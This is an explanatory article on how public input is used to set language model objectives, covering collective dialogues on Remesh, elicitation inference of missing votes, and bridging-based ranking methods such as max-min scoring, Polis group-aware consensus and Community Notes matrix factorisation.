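# Setting Language Model Objectives Through Public Input: Collective Dialogues and Bridging-Based Ranking

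## What does it mean for the public to set a language model's objectives?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models. The companies that build these models have to decide how the models should behave, including what they refuse to do, how they handle disputed political questions, and what they say to someone in distress. Since 2023, several research groups, some of them inside or funded by those companies, have tried giving part of that decision to ordinary people. In one version, a representative sample of the public discusses a question online, an algorithm finds statements that opposing groups accept, and those statements become objectives for the model. Experts and engineers then work out what behaviour would serve the objectives.

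### How developers shape a model's behaviour

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a", which is likely to be followed by "time". A model with only this training continues a prompt in whatever way its training text makes probable, so it may well respond to a request for a methamphetamine recipe with a recipe. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further to favour some answers over others. They can do this with human ratings, a written constitution or scoring rules, and each of these methods brings in somebody's values.

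Suppose a person writes to a chatbot late at night, very upset, about to quit a job and leave a partner. To train the chatbot with human ratings, developers have it produce two replies, and a rater picks the better one, following the company's guidance. They use many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a number estimating how well raters would like it, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Caputo points out, nobody has to define "helpful" for this to work, because the raters' choices stand in for a definition. The drawback is that the company's guidance settles some questions of value and the raters settle the rest, one reply at a time, mostly without writing down what they decided.

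A constitution is a written list of principles that makes more of a model's objectives explicit. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model takes over much of the human raters' work and judges replies against the list. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) chose this method for their work on public input in *Collective Constitutional AI* because anyone can read the principles and, in theory, anyone could supply them, although the developer does so by default.

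Whoever writes the list of principles only partly controls how they are applied. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) cites the principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which leaves the judging model to decide what counts as good. Human judges have the same latitude, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports that annotators differ in which principles they put first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that better drafting cannot remove this latitude, because a general principle never determines how it applies to a particular case.

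Rule-based rewards narrow that latitude. The developer writes precise rules about observable behaviour, a grader model checks how well a reply follows each one, and a formula turns the results into a score. Whether a reply opens by acknowledging the user's distress, for example, is close to a matter of fact, so checking it takes little value judgement. Nearly all the value judgement is in choosing the rules, which the developer again usually does.

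OpenAI decides what goes into its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the result. The same post acknowledges that defining "helpful and safe" requires value judgments that a more intelligent model would not settle. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a descending order of authority in which OpenAI writes the text and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer within what remains. OpenAI does take outside comments, but *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical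 AI* (2026) finds that current alignment techniques, with few exceptions, give the public no meaningful role. It contrasts this with lawmaking, where citizens can lobby legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries.

### Objectives, rules and public will

A company that wants to ask the public still has to decide what to ask about. Konya and colleagues distinguish normative objectives from rules, two things that ratings and constitutions tend to mix. A **normative objective** is an outcome that a model should bring about or avoid, or a value that limits how it does so. A **rule** is a precise instruction about observable behaviour that somebody expects will help achieve an objective.

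For a chatbot answering a person in distress, "the user avoids impulsive actions" is an objective, and "always acknowledge the user's distress first" is a rule. The objective concerns what happens to the person, while one can check whether the chatbot followed the rule from its reply alone. Compassion can be an objective too, one that limits how the chatbot achieves other objectives. A chatbot that frightened the user out of acting rashly would achieve the outcome but violate compassion. Matching rules to objectives takes some knowledge. The mental-health professionals who worked with Konya and colleagues linked the acknowledgement rule closely to compassion. For avoiding impulsive actions, one of the rules they favoured was to give no unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling the user to leave a partner.

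The reason for asking the public about objectives, and leaving rules to experts, is a problem that Konya and colleagues call normative-empirical conflation: a person's verdict on a reply mixes what the person wants with a guess about what the reply will cause. They write the verdict of a person *h* on an action *a* as

$$\phi(h,a)=\sum_f \phi(h,f)\,\Delta p_h(f\mid a)$$

where *f* runs over possible futures, φ(*h*,*f*) is how well a future matches what the person wants, and Δp is the change in that future's probability which this person expects from the action. Take two invented voters, Ana and Ben, who care about one thing only, that the user does nothing impulsive, and give it a weight of 1. Ana expects an opening line of sympathy to raise the chance of that by 10 percentage points. Ben thinks sympathy feeds the mood and lowers it by 5. Their verdicts are +0.10 and −0.05, so they vote on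 opposite sides of the rule while wanting exactly the same thing.

The proposed repair is to collect the public's support for each objective *j*, written φ(*H*,*j*) for the group *H*, and to combine it with the best available forecast, Δp*, in place of everybody's private one:

$$\phi(H,a)\approx\sum_j \phi(H,j)\,\Delta p^{*}(j\mid a)$$

For now, human experts make that forecast. The separation between objectives and forecasts is useful but incomplete. People presumably want a distressed user to avoid impulsive acts because they expect such acts to end badly, so that objective already includes a prediction. And an expert who accepts a rule that helps one objective and harms another is making a value judgment.

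**Public will** is what people want for the future after considering it, rather than a quick preference between two answers. The idea comes from *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), which starts from Thomas Hobbes's account of the will as the last appetite or aversion before a person acts. The paper extends this account from single acts to all possible futures, and defines the will of humanity as the set of everyone's individual wills. That set includes all their disagreements, so reaching a decision requires some way of combining wills, and the paper takes no firm position on which way is right.

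Much of the research on AI values doesn't distinguish preferences from considered judgements. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers. Of those papers, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values.

### Why a fair procedure might settle what argument cannot

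A company could hire moral philosophers to set its model's objectives instead of asking the public. The main argument against this comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he supposes that someone has become confident of the true moral theory. That person would still have no reliable way to convince everyone else because, as the political philosopher John Rawls held, reasonable people have conflicting beliefs about value that evidence does not resolve. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then impose it on people who reject it, and Gabriel warns that this could lead to domination. He therefore asks which principles people could accept as free and equal parties who will continue to disagree about morality.

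Such acceptance is plausible because the parties need to agree only on how AI should behave, and each may accept a principle for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's example is human rights, which some people endorse because they believe life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights promote welfare. The distress case seems to work the same way. One voter has religious reasons for wanting the user to avoid impulsive acts, and another wants this because regret is painful.

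Gabriel also considers which principles people would hypothetically agree to behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Voting and public discussion have the advantage that they can show people *have* endorsed a principle, while the thought experiment shows at most that they would. In his view, actual endorsement makes principles legitimate and binding in a way that a good justification alone does not. In later work, which the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Matter of Principle* summarises, he goes further and treats whatever principles fair processes produce as the proper target for alignment.

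The weak point, which Gabriel discusses at length, is that people can agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. He discusses a comparison by Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and whom they bound. Members of the public who vote for "compassion" could likewise be agreeing only on the word. Gabriel wants a procedure whose results are both concrete and widely acceptable, which is difficult because vaguer objectives are easier to support. He also wants some protection against widespread moral error, because people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal and present majorities may be doing the same.

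### Adding up preferences, or reasoning together

Requiring fairness does not determine how to get from many opinions to one result. Huang and colleagues name two schools of thought on this question, social choice theory and deliberative theory.

Social choice theory studies rules for combining individual preferences into a collective one. It applies to training on human ratings, which turns many separate choices between replies into one scale. Combining preferences has long-known difficulties, some of them mathematical. Suppose three people rank three replies to the distressed user: an expression of sympathy, a helpline number, and a question.

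| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | sympathy | helpline | question |
| Voter 2 | helpline | question | sympathy |
| Voter 3 | question | sympathy | helpline |

Two of the three prefer sympathy to the helpline, two prefer the helpline to the question, and two prefer the question to sympathy, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must violate at least one very mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel adds that individual preferences are themselves inconsistent and change with the wording of a question, and that a sum of satisfied preferences doesn't show whose preferences were left unsatisfied.

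Deliberative theorists object to taking preferences as given. They think people should hear reasons and reconsider their preferences before those preferences are counted. In James Fishkin's deliberative polls, the standard example, a representative sample learns about an issue, discusses it in small groups, and answers the same poll before and after. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the result is hypothetical, since it describes what the public would think given a better chance to consider the matter, and that the organisers still choose the options.

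Online platforms such as Polis borrow from both schools. Participants write the statements themselves, so unexpected ideas can come up, and then everybody votes on them, so an algorithm can add up the results. But participants may not deliberate much. Someone who reads thirty statements and clicks "agree" or "disagree" sees other views without having to defend any, and Revel and Pénigaud judge that such tools invite participants to reflect on their own position only minimally, if at all.

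Revel and Pénigaud disagree more deeply with Konya and colleagues, who hold that a public will exists and that technology can sense it. Revel and Pénigaud hold that the collective will is indeterminate. Some representations of it are better than others, but it does not exist independently of the procedures used to find it. They want the results to guide decisions, and warn against making them binding. If they are right, a different procedure with the same participants could have produced different and equally defensible objectives. That would weaken the claim to have measured a public will. It would do less damage to Gabriel's argument, which requires the procedure to be fair but does not require it to measure anything.

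### From Polis and Remesh to OpenAI's grants

Governments and companies were using these tools well before anyone applied them to chatbots. On Polis, participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Remesh, which Andrew Konya co-founded, runs collective dialogues, which are moderated sessions where many people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. Remesh's developers had already worked with the United Nations and large companies, according to a talk in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024).

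Work on public input turned to language models on 25 May 2023, when OpenAI announced ten $100,000 grants in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) for experiments in how to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI asked for a process in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by transparent means. Each team had about three months to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by 20 October. The suggested questions included when, if ever, an AI assistant should offer emotional support. OpenAI said the results would not bind it for now, and that it cared more about better methods than about the answers.

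OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. One of the ten winning teams used Remesh to write policies for AI assistants. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants read a draft that experts had improved, commented on it, and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The organisers then revised the draft to address objectors' concerns. OpenAI reported that every guideline the team produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike.

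OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to bring public input into its own models. In the 2024 talk, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, acknowledged mixed motives. He said that no small group deserves trust to choose for everyone, but also that models that behave as people wish are less likely to provoke harsh legislation and sell better in local markets. Other groups ran their own experiments. In 2023 Huang and colleagues, at Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, fine-tuned a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) had the public set objectives for chatbots that answer mental-health questions. In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI compared the views of over 1,000 people worldwide with its Model Spec and adopted some changes where the two differed.

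### From discussion to model behaviour

The mental-health experiment covers every step from a discussion among strangers to a number that a developer can use to train a model. Members of the public take part in the discussion and both rounds of voting, while experts, engineers and software carry out the other steps.

1. A representative sample learns about the kind of conversation at issue, discusses it, and writes statements about what a chatbot should achieve, avoid or respect.
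2. Participants vote on some of each other's statements. Nobody can read them all, so software predicts the missing votes, a technique known as elicitation inference.
3. An algorithm ranks the statements by how well differing groups support them, instead of by total support. This is bridging-based ranking.
4. A language model condenses the leading statements into draft objectives, and experts correct the drafts.
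5. A second sample votes on the objectives, and the organisers keep those with enough support both overall and in the least favourable group.
6. Experts write rules that they expect to achieve the objectives, and judge whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.
7. A grader model scores the chatbot's replies against the rules. The developer can use the combined score to fine-tune the chatbot, to block low-scoring replies while it is in use, or to test it before release.

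## How does a collective dialogue gather and measure opinions?

In the mental-health experiment, the first two steps took place on Remesh. A Remesh dialogue looks to participants much like a text chat with a moderator. It has no audio or video, and participants answer anonymously. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 60 dialogues in the United Nations' peacebuilding work since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. It also describes the researchers' own dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

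Ovadya (2023) calls platforms of this kind collective response systems in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*. A collective dialogue has several rounds of answering and voting, so that later answers can build on earlier results.

### What a participant does

People join by clicking a link. In the mental-health study, Konya and colleagues asked participants for consent several times because the subject included suicide. They also collected details such as age, religion, political party and household income. The organisers then explained what would happen and how they would use the answers. After that, in a short education stage, they described one kind of conversation that people have with chatbots and gave examples.

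In the first open questions, the organisers asked participants for relevant personal experiences and for the trade-offs that make such conversations tricky. They then asked what the chatbot's objectives should be.

For each open question, a participant types one answer and then evaluates other people's. In an agreement vote, the participant reads one answer and agrees or disagrees with it. In a paired choice, the participant reads two answers and picks the better one. Remesh collects equal numbers of both because each provides information the other lacks. Agreement votes don't show which of two answers matters more to someone who agrees with both. Konya and colleagues point out in their survey of deliberative technologies that paired choices don't show whether someone likes all the answers or hates all of them.

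Remesh shows each voter a random selection of answers, with every answer equally likely to be picked. This serves a principle Ovadya calls fair hearing, meaning that every answer gets a chance to win the group's support. On a forum such as Reddit, by contrast, a comment that collects votes rises up the page, where more people see it and vote on it.

According to Remesh's *Participant Experience*, when the time for a question runs out, participants see their own answer with the percentage of the group that agrees with it. They can also open a selection of other answers. Software chooses this selection so that each participant should find at least one answer they prefer to nearly all the rest, which gives a view that a minority holds strongly a good chance of appearing. The moderator sees more, including the level of agreement in each segment of the sample, and can change the next question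 in response.

### Live and asynchronous sessions

The process described so far is for a live session, where everyone takes part at once and each question takes a few minutes. In an asynchronous session, people work through a fixed script whenever it suits them. Remesh recommends 30 to 60 minutes for a live session, which can hold 1,000 people, and 10 to 20 minutes for an asynchronous one, which can hold 5,000. Live participants vote until the timer stops, while asynchronous participants cast up to 10 votes per question.

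Asynchronous sessions are easier to organise, but *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* lists two drawbacks. The moderator can't follow up an unexpected answer with the same people, because a change to the script reaches only later participants. Participants also never see how much of the group agreed with them or which answers were selected as representative, though they still read and vote on answers from earlier participants.

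The second loss seems more serious. Under Ovadya's definition, a series of questions is a dialogue if participants write new answers in light of earlier results. Without the group's results, an asynchronous session is closer to a survey with open questions and some reading in between. As a compromise, the peacebuilding project explained the context on a video call, started each dialogue live, and then reopened it for a few days for people who had missed it.

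### Why most of the votes are missing

In the mental-health study's first dialogue, around 300 participants wrote more than 1,000 statements about outcomes and values. Voting on all of them would have taken each person nearly three hours at ten seconds a statement. Instead, about 10 people, roughly 3% of the participants, voted on whether they agreed with each statement.

The shortage is worse within any one segment. People aged 18 to 24 made up 11% of the study's sample, so a typical statement would have received about one vote from them. Yet the next step requires an estimate of how every age group, party and religion feels about every statement. Near-duplicate statements add to the shortage by splitting the available votes between them, which is one reason moderators sometimes delete them, according to Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) in *AI and the Future of Digital Public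 Squares*.

### How software predicts the missing votes

Elicitation inference estimates the missing votes by using correlations between people's opinions. If people who like one statement tend to dislike another, a vote on the first is evidence about the second. Streaming services use the same idea to guess what a customer will want to watch.

A latent factor model turns this into numbers. In a simple version, each statement *j* has a general appeal *b* and a slant *y*, each person *i* has a position *x*, and the probability that the person agrees is

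$$P(i\text{ agrees with }j)=\sigma(b_j+x_i\,y_j),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The function σ converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of zero giving 50%. The software chooses the positions and slants that make the votes people cast as probable as possible, subject to a penalty or limit that discourages extreme values. They are "latent" because the software infers them from the voting pattern instead of receiving them as input, and a human reader has to work out what they mean.

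Here is an invented example with four people and three desired outcomes for the distressed user. Words are real votes and percentages are predictions.

| | The user feels heard | A relative finds out | The user decides without being steered | Position *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | agree | agree | disagree | +1 |
| Dev | agree | disagree | agree | −1 |
| Elif | 88% | agree | 27% | +0.5 |
| Farid | agree | 27% | agree | −0.5 |
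| Appeal *b* | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Slant *y* | 0 | 2 | −2 | |

A reader might read the position as a scale from leaving the user alone (negative) to stepping in (positive). Elif's only vote matches Carla's, so the model places her on Carla's side but closer to zero. Her score for "decides without being steered" is 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which gives a 27% chance of agreement. The statement about feeling heard has no slant, so her chance of agreeing with it depends only on its general appeal and is 88%.

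The predictions can change a result. Two of the three people who voted on "a relative finds out" agreed with it, which is 67%. That figure is too high because Farid, who would probably have disagreed, happened not to see the statement. If the software fills in his likely disagreement, support falls to 50%.

Paired choices fit into the same model. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Varga and colleagues, 2019) describes an early Remesh model in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Elif's score is 2 for feeling heard and 1 for telling a relative, so she would choose the first with probability σ(1), or 73%. For a fixed number of votes, the early model's predictions were most accurate when about half the votes were paired choices, though the mix made only a small difference.

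A model built on votes alone has no data from which to predict votes on a new statement. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) therefore combined a latent factor model with a large language model in a system called STUMP, described in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. STUMP can apply what it has learned from one sample, context or language to another. For instance, if an earlier group had voted on "a family member is told", those votes could presumably help predict votes on "a relative finds out".

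Their other main finding was that, with suitable ways of choosing which votes to collect, the number needed from each person stayed constant as the numbers of people and statements grew. Suppose that 20 votes each is enough. If 300 people write 300 statements, they cast 6,000 of the 90,000 possible votes, or 1 in 15. With 3,000 people and 3,000 statements, they cast 1 in 150. Needing only a constant number of votes per person would make very large dialogues feasible, but it also means that predictions make up a growing share of the table.

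### How accurate the predictions are

Revel and Pénigaud report that the 2022 system was 75 to 80% accurate. The 2019 model was nearly as accurate without using a language model. Bilich and colleagues recruited 111 people online, who produced an average of 136 answers per question, with about 1,500 agreement votes and 1,500 paired choices. Given about 15 data points on an answer, the model predicted the remaining agreement votes with 70 to 80% accuracy, and more data helped little. Estimating the uncertainty in its results took about ten seconds of computing, whereas a more exhaustive statistical method took 23 minutes, far too long for a live session.

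Between a fifth and a quarter of STUMP's predicted votes are wrong. How good that accuracy is depends on how one-sided the real votes were. If participants agreed with 70% of what they read, a program that always guessed "agree" would be right 70% of the time.

Mistakes about individuals matter less when estimating a percentage for the whole group, because a wrong "agree" can offset a wrong "disagree". With 15 data points per person, Bilich and colleagues put the uncertainty in the group's overall agreement at 1.5 percentage points. But that figure is the model's own estimate, and errors offset each other only if they fall about equally on both sides, which may well not happen in a small segment. With only one real vote on a statement from the 18-to-24-year-olds, the software has to infer their view mostly from how they voted on other statements and how other people voted on this one. If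 young people differed from everyone else on just that issue, the difference would be hard to detect.

Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worried about a related mistake in the peacebuilding project, where a statement both sides could accept might drop out because the software wrongly predicted low agreement in one small subgroup. The opposite error, letting through a statement that a subgroup dislikes, is easier to catch. In the mental-health study, predicted votes helped decide which ideas reached the ballot. A second sample then voted on every final objective, and only these real votes decided which ones passed. That vote could not recover a good idea that the software had wrongly screened out in the first round.

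### Polis, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

A Polis conversation has a single prompt and stays open for days, weeks or months. Participants can vote on statements and submit their own, as much or as little as they like, but they can't reply to statements. Polis collects no paired choices. It tends to show people the statements whose votes will best reveal how opinion divides, while Remesh picks statements at random. Polis uses the votes to draw a live map of opinion groups.

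Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to work out how to regulate Uber. Participants first split into two opposing camps, but points of agreement emerged as more people took part. The digital-democracy leader Audrey Tang took those points into talks with Uber and taxi drivers, and new regulations followed. Taiwan has since used Polis similarly on dozens of issues, with more than 200,000 participants in all.

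The older formats involve far more talking. In a deliberative poll, people spend a weekend moving between small moderated groups and larger sessions where experts answer the groups' questions. Citizens' assemblies go further, with members chosen by lottery who study an issue, question experts and affected groups, and write recommendations together.

| | Remesh dialogue | Polis | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly |
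|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | up to thousands | up to thousands | random sample in small groups | about 100, by lottery |
| Time per person | 15–60 minutes | as long as they like | a weekend | 5–30 days |
| Contact | read and vote on answers | read and vote on statements | moderated discussion | moderated discussion |
| Experts | prepared materials | prepared materials | panels answer questions | members can request experts |
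| Result | agreement with each answer | map of opinion groups | change in opinion | written recommendations |

Low cost is the main attraction of the online formats. Assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars and take months to arrange. Each of the three policy processes in *Democratic Policy Development* took about two weeks and cost between $9,544 and $12,000. Each involved at least 1,500 Americans, who wrote around 5,000 answers and cast nearly 100,000 votes.

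The difference in cost is smaller than those figures suggest, because the figures for the dialogues cover only recruiting participants. Goldberg and colleagues find that the largest expense in such projects is usually staff time, including dozens of hours to interpret a single dialogue in depth. But an assembly's budget pays for days of discussion, while someone who spends an hour in each of two dialogues gives the subject less time than an assembly member does in a morning.

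### Is this deliberation?

In their survey of deliberative technologies, Konya and colleagues call deliberation collective when several people face a shared decision and can change their views by discussing it with one another. They accept that the usual way of deliberating works only in small groups. In a group of a few hundred, people can't hear and answer everything that is said, as they could in a group of ten. A collective dialogue keeps part of the exchange by letting each person read a sample of what the others think.

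*Democratic Policy Development* tried to test whether reading a sample changes anyone's mind. In the first and second dialogues of its policy processes, the organisers asked people before and after whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share saying yes rose every time. In the third dialogue, they asked people whether they supported the policy, had them evaluate its clauses one by one, and asked again. Support also rose every time. The paper presents both results as basic evidence that taking part changed people's views in the way deliberation should.

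The first result is about confidence in the public, and doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about medical advice or vaccines. Participants had just spent an hour giving their views after hearing how important those views were, which gave them an obvious reason to rate public input more highly.

The rise in support after the clause-by-clause vote is also weak evidence of reasoning, because participants exchanged no arguments between the two questions. Some may have supported the policy more because they now knew what was in it, which is a good reason but requires only reading. Others may have felt they could hardly reject the whole policy after approving most of its clauses. Familiarity alone could also have raised support. There was no comparison group to separate these explanations, whereas organisers of deliberative polls sometimes put the same questions to people who did not take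 part. The evidence would also be more convincing if support had occasionally fallen, since good objections should sometimes turn people against a policy.

The mental-health study used the same order of questions. Participants voted on the objectives as a whole, then one by one, then as a whole again, and the study's figure for overall support comes from the last vote. Whatever raised support in 2023 could also have raised it in this study.

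Across the 2023 dialogues, 87% of participants tended to find the experience enjoyable or meaningful, and 75% tended to trust the process. These reactions matter for whether people will accept the results, but a pleasant survey could get equally high ratings.

Critics object to the format itself. Goldberg and colleagues, several of whom build or study these tools, concede that collective dialogues typically lack the depth of reasoning and some of the humanising effect of face-to-face discussion. A participant who votes "disagree" doesn't have to say why, and the person who wrote the statement can't ask. Ovadya, who favours these systems, says a single round on its own will elicit only "gut opinions, not considered judgments".

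*Democratic Policy Development* defends the impersonal format as deliberate and argues that it reduces bias. In a meeting, confident speakers take up more of the time, and deliberative polls need trained moderators to make sure everyone is heard. On Remesh, each person submits one answer per question, and the software gives each answer the same chance of being read. Answers are anonymous, so voters can't defer to a speaker's status or dismiss a statement because of who made it. The format also suits large groups, since a thousand people speaking in turn would need days to get through one question.

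This is a good defence of equal hearing, which many face-to-face meetings fail to provide. It doesn't answer the complaint about reasons, because people can give an answer a fair hearing without thinking hard about it. Equal hearing may be enough for finding agreement that already exists among people who rarely listen to each other. But it isn't enough to show that a dialogue reveals *considered* views, and the before-and-after questions don't show that either. Ovadya recommends using these systems alongside deeper deliberation where possible. For example, a citizens' assembly could use one to collect ideas from the wider public and then argue about them in person.

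## How does bridging-based ranking find statements that opposed groups share?

After elicitation inference, the organisers have to turn their estimates of how much of each segment agrees with each statement into a ranking. Ranking by total support favours whatever the largest group likes. Suppose a sample has 70 supporters of one party and 30 of another. A statement that everyone in the larger party and nobody in the smaller one agrees with gets 70%, and beats a statement that 65% of each party agrees with. Bridging-based ranking puts the second statement ahead because it has support in both parties.

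Bridging-based ranking comes from work on social media. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn observe that most platforms rank posts by the clicks, comments and shares they are likely to get. Outrage attracts plenty of all three, so anyone who needs attention, including politicians, has a reason to be divisive. In 2022 Ovadya proposed giving prominence to material that people on different sides respond well to, so that people could get attention by appealing across divides. According to Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, an Australian policy forum called YourView had already tried a version of this in 2012.

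Bridging-based ranking aims to increase understanding and trust across divides. Software can't observe trust, so working versions mostly measure approval from people who usually disagree with each other. But a video of puppies may win approval from every side without helping anyone understand their opponents. This gap between approval and understanding matters less for choosing a model's objectives, because the organisers are looking for shared approval. Remesh dialogues, Polis and the fact-checking system Community Notes each measure shared approval differently.

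### Scoring by the least favourable segment

The Remesh studies on AI policy ranked statements by max-min bridging agreement. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of segment *j* that agrees with statement *i*, the score across *N* segments is

$$b_i=\min(a_{i1},a_{i2},\dots,a_{iN})$$

If 80% of Democrats, 75% of Independents and 62% of Republicans agree with a statement, it scores 62%, the lowest of the three. *Democratic Policy Development* compares this to the rule, associated with Rawls, of judging a society by how its worst-off member fares. In this comparison, the members are segments rather than individuals.

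The paper's 2023 dialogue on vaccines shows what the score can and can't do. The organisers asked how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when doctors disagree or the public is debating the matter. One page of results covers 273 people, split by age, religion and gender into segments of 82 to 152. It lists eleven statements that all had 55% agreement overall, including these seven, shortened here:

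| Statement | Overall | Lowest segment |
|---|---|---|
| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC, the US public health agency | 55% | 46% (under 34) |
| Give only information from the American Medical Association | 55% | 46% (under 34) |
| Rely heavily on sources like the CDC and the World Health Organization | 55% | 49% (not religious) |
| State only well-known facts from both sides | 55% | 51% (under 34) |
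| Say there is a debate and explain the arguments | 55% | 51% (not religious) |
| Steer clear of the topic and leave it to professionals | 55% | 51% (women) |
| Nobody should take the vaccine until there are proper human studies | 55% | 51% (55 and over) |

Total support doesn't distinguish between these statements. Max-min ranks two of them below the rest because only 46% of the youngest participants accepted them.

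But the statements tied at 51% include explaining the debate and avoiding the topic, and an assistant can't do both. Each had 55% support overall, so the software's estimates imply that at least 10% of participants agreed with both. Those participants may have found either approach acceptable rather than answered carelessly. The formula measures shared support for each statement separately, so it doesn't check whether the statements are consistent with each other.

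Bridging-based ranking doesn't check facts either. The statement about human studies also reached 51%, even though vaccines go through human trials before regulators approve them. It reached that score even though it is about what people should do instead of what the assistant should do.

None of these statements had much support, and a ranking might well have left them all out. But two statements at the top of the list could conflict in the same way, so somebody has to check. In this project, the facilitators did so when they picked a coherent set of clauses from a longer computer-generated list. Under the final policy, the assistant should present a range of evidence when there is no medical consensus, and 64% of the public supported that clause.

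### Multiplying agreement across opinion groups

Segments based on age or religion help only if those traits divide people. Polis instead groups people by how they vote. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the steps in *Polis*.

1. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering +1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
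2. A standard technique called principal components analysis compresses the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two, three, four or five groups, and the software keeps the number that gives the most distinct groups.
4. For each group *g* and statement *c*, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees:

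$$P(g,c)=\frac{1+A(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

*A* is the number of "agree" votes from the group, and *N* is the group's total number of votes on the statement. The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when the group has cast only a few votes. The estimate is 50% with no votes, 80% with three "agree" votes out of three, and 97% with thirty out of thirty.

Group-aware consensus is the product of these probabilities over all groups:

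$$C(c)=\prod_{g} P(g,c)$$

A group that mostly rejects a statement lowers the product, whatever the group's size. Unlike max-min, the product also rises with stronger support in the other groups. A statement with 98% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.69, while one with 80% in both scores 0.64. Max-min would rank the second statement higher because its lowest support is 80%, compared with 70% for the first.

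Huang and colleagues used this score to choose principles for their public constitution. Polis divided participants into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, and the statements' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The team kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which is the score a statement gets when about 85% of each group agrees with it.

That cut-off would have been stricter if the software had found more groups. With three groups, a statement needs about 90% agreement in each to reach 0.723, and with five it needs about 94%. The score is a product of numbers below one, so it shrinks with each group added. When a conversation moves from two groups to three, a statement can therefore lose its "consensus" status even if nobody changes a vote. Polis switches to a new number of groups only after that number has come out best four times in a row, which keeps the display steady but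 doesn't make scores comparable between conversations.

### Rewarding approval that viewpoint doesn't explain

Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), does not sort raters into groups. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The platform shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints tend to find it helpful.

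Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method, which they call matrix factorisation. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

The term μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. When both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's score, which is high only if raters like the note more than expected from their leniency and viewpoints.

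This model is nearly the same as the latent factor model that predicts missing votes in a dialogue. The dialogue model uses a statement's general appeal and slant to predict those votes, while Community Notes takes the general appeal as its result.

The software finds all these numbers by making the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{ratings}}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+0.15\,(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2)+0.03\,(f_n^2+f_u^2)$$

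The squared differences between actual and predicted ratings penalise wrong predictions, and the other terms penalise large values. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty weights to 0.15 for intercepts (μ, *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ) and 0.03 for viewpoints. Because the penalty for a large intercept is five times that for an equally large viewpoint, the software attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible and attributes only the remainder to the note.

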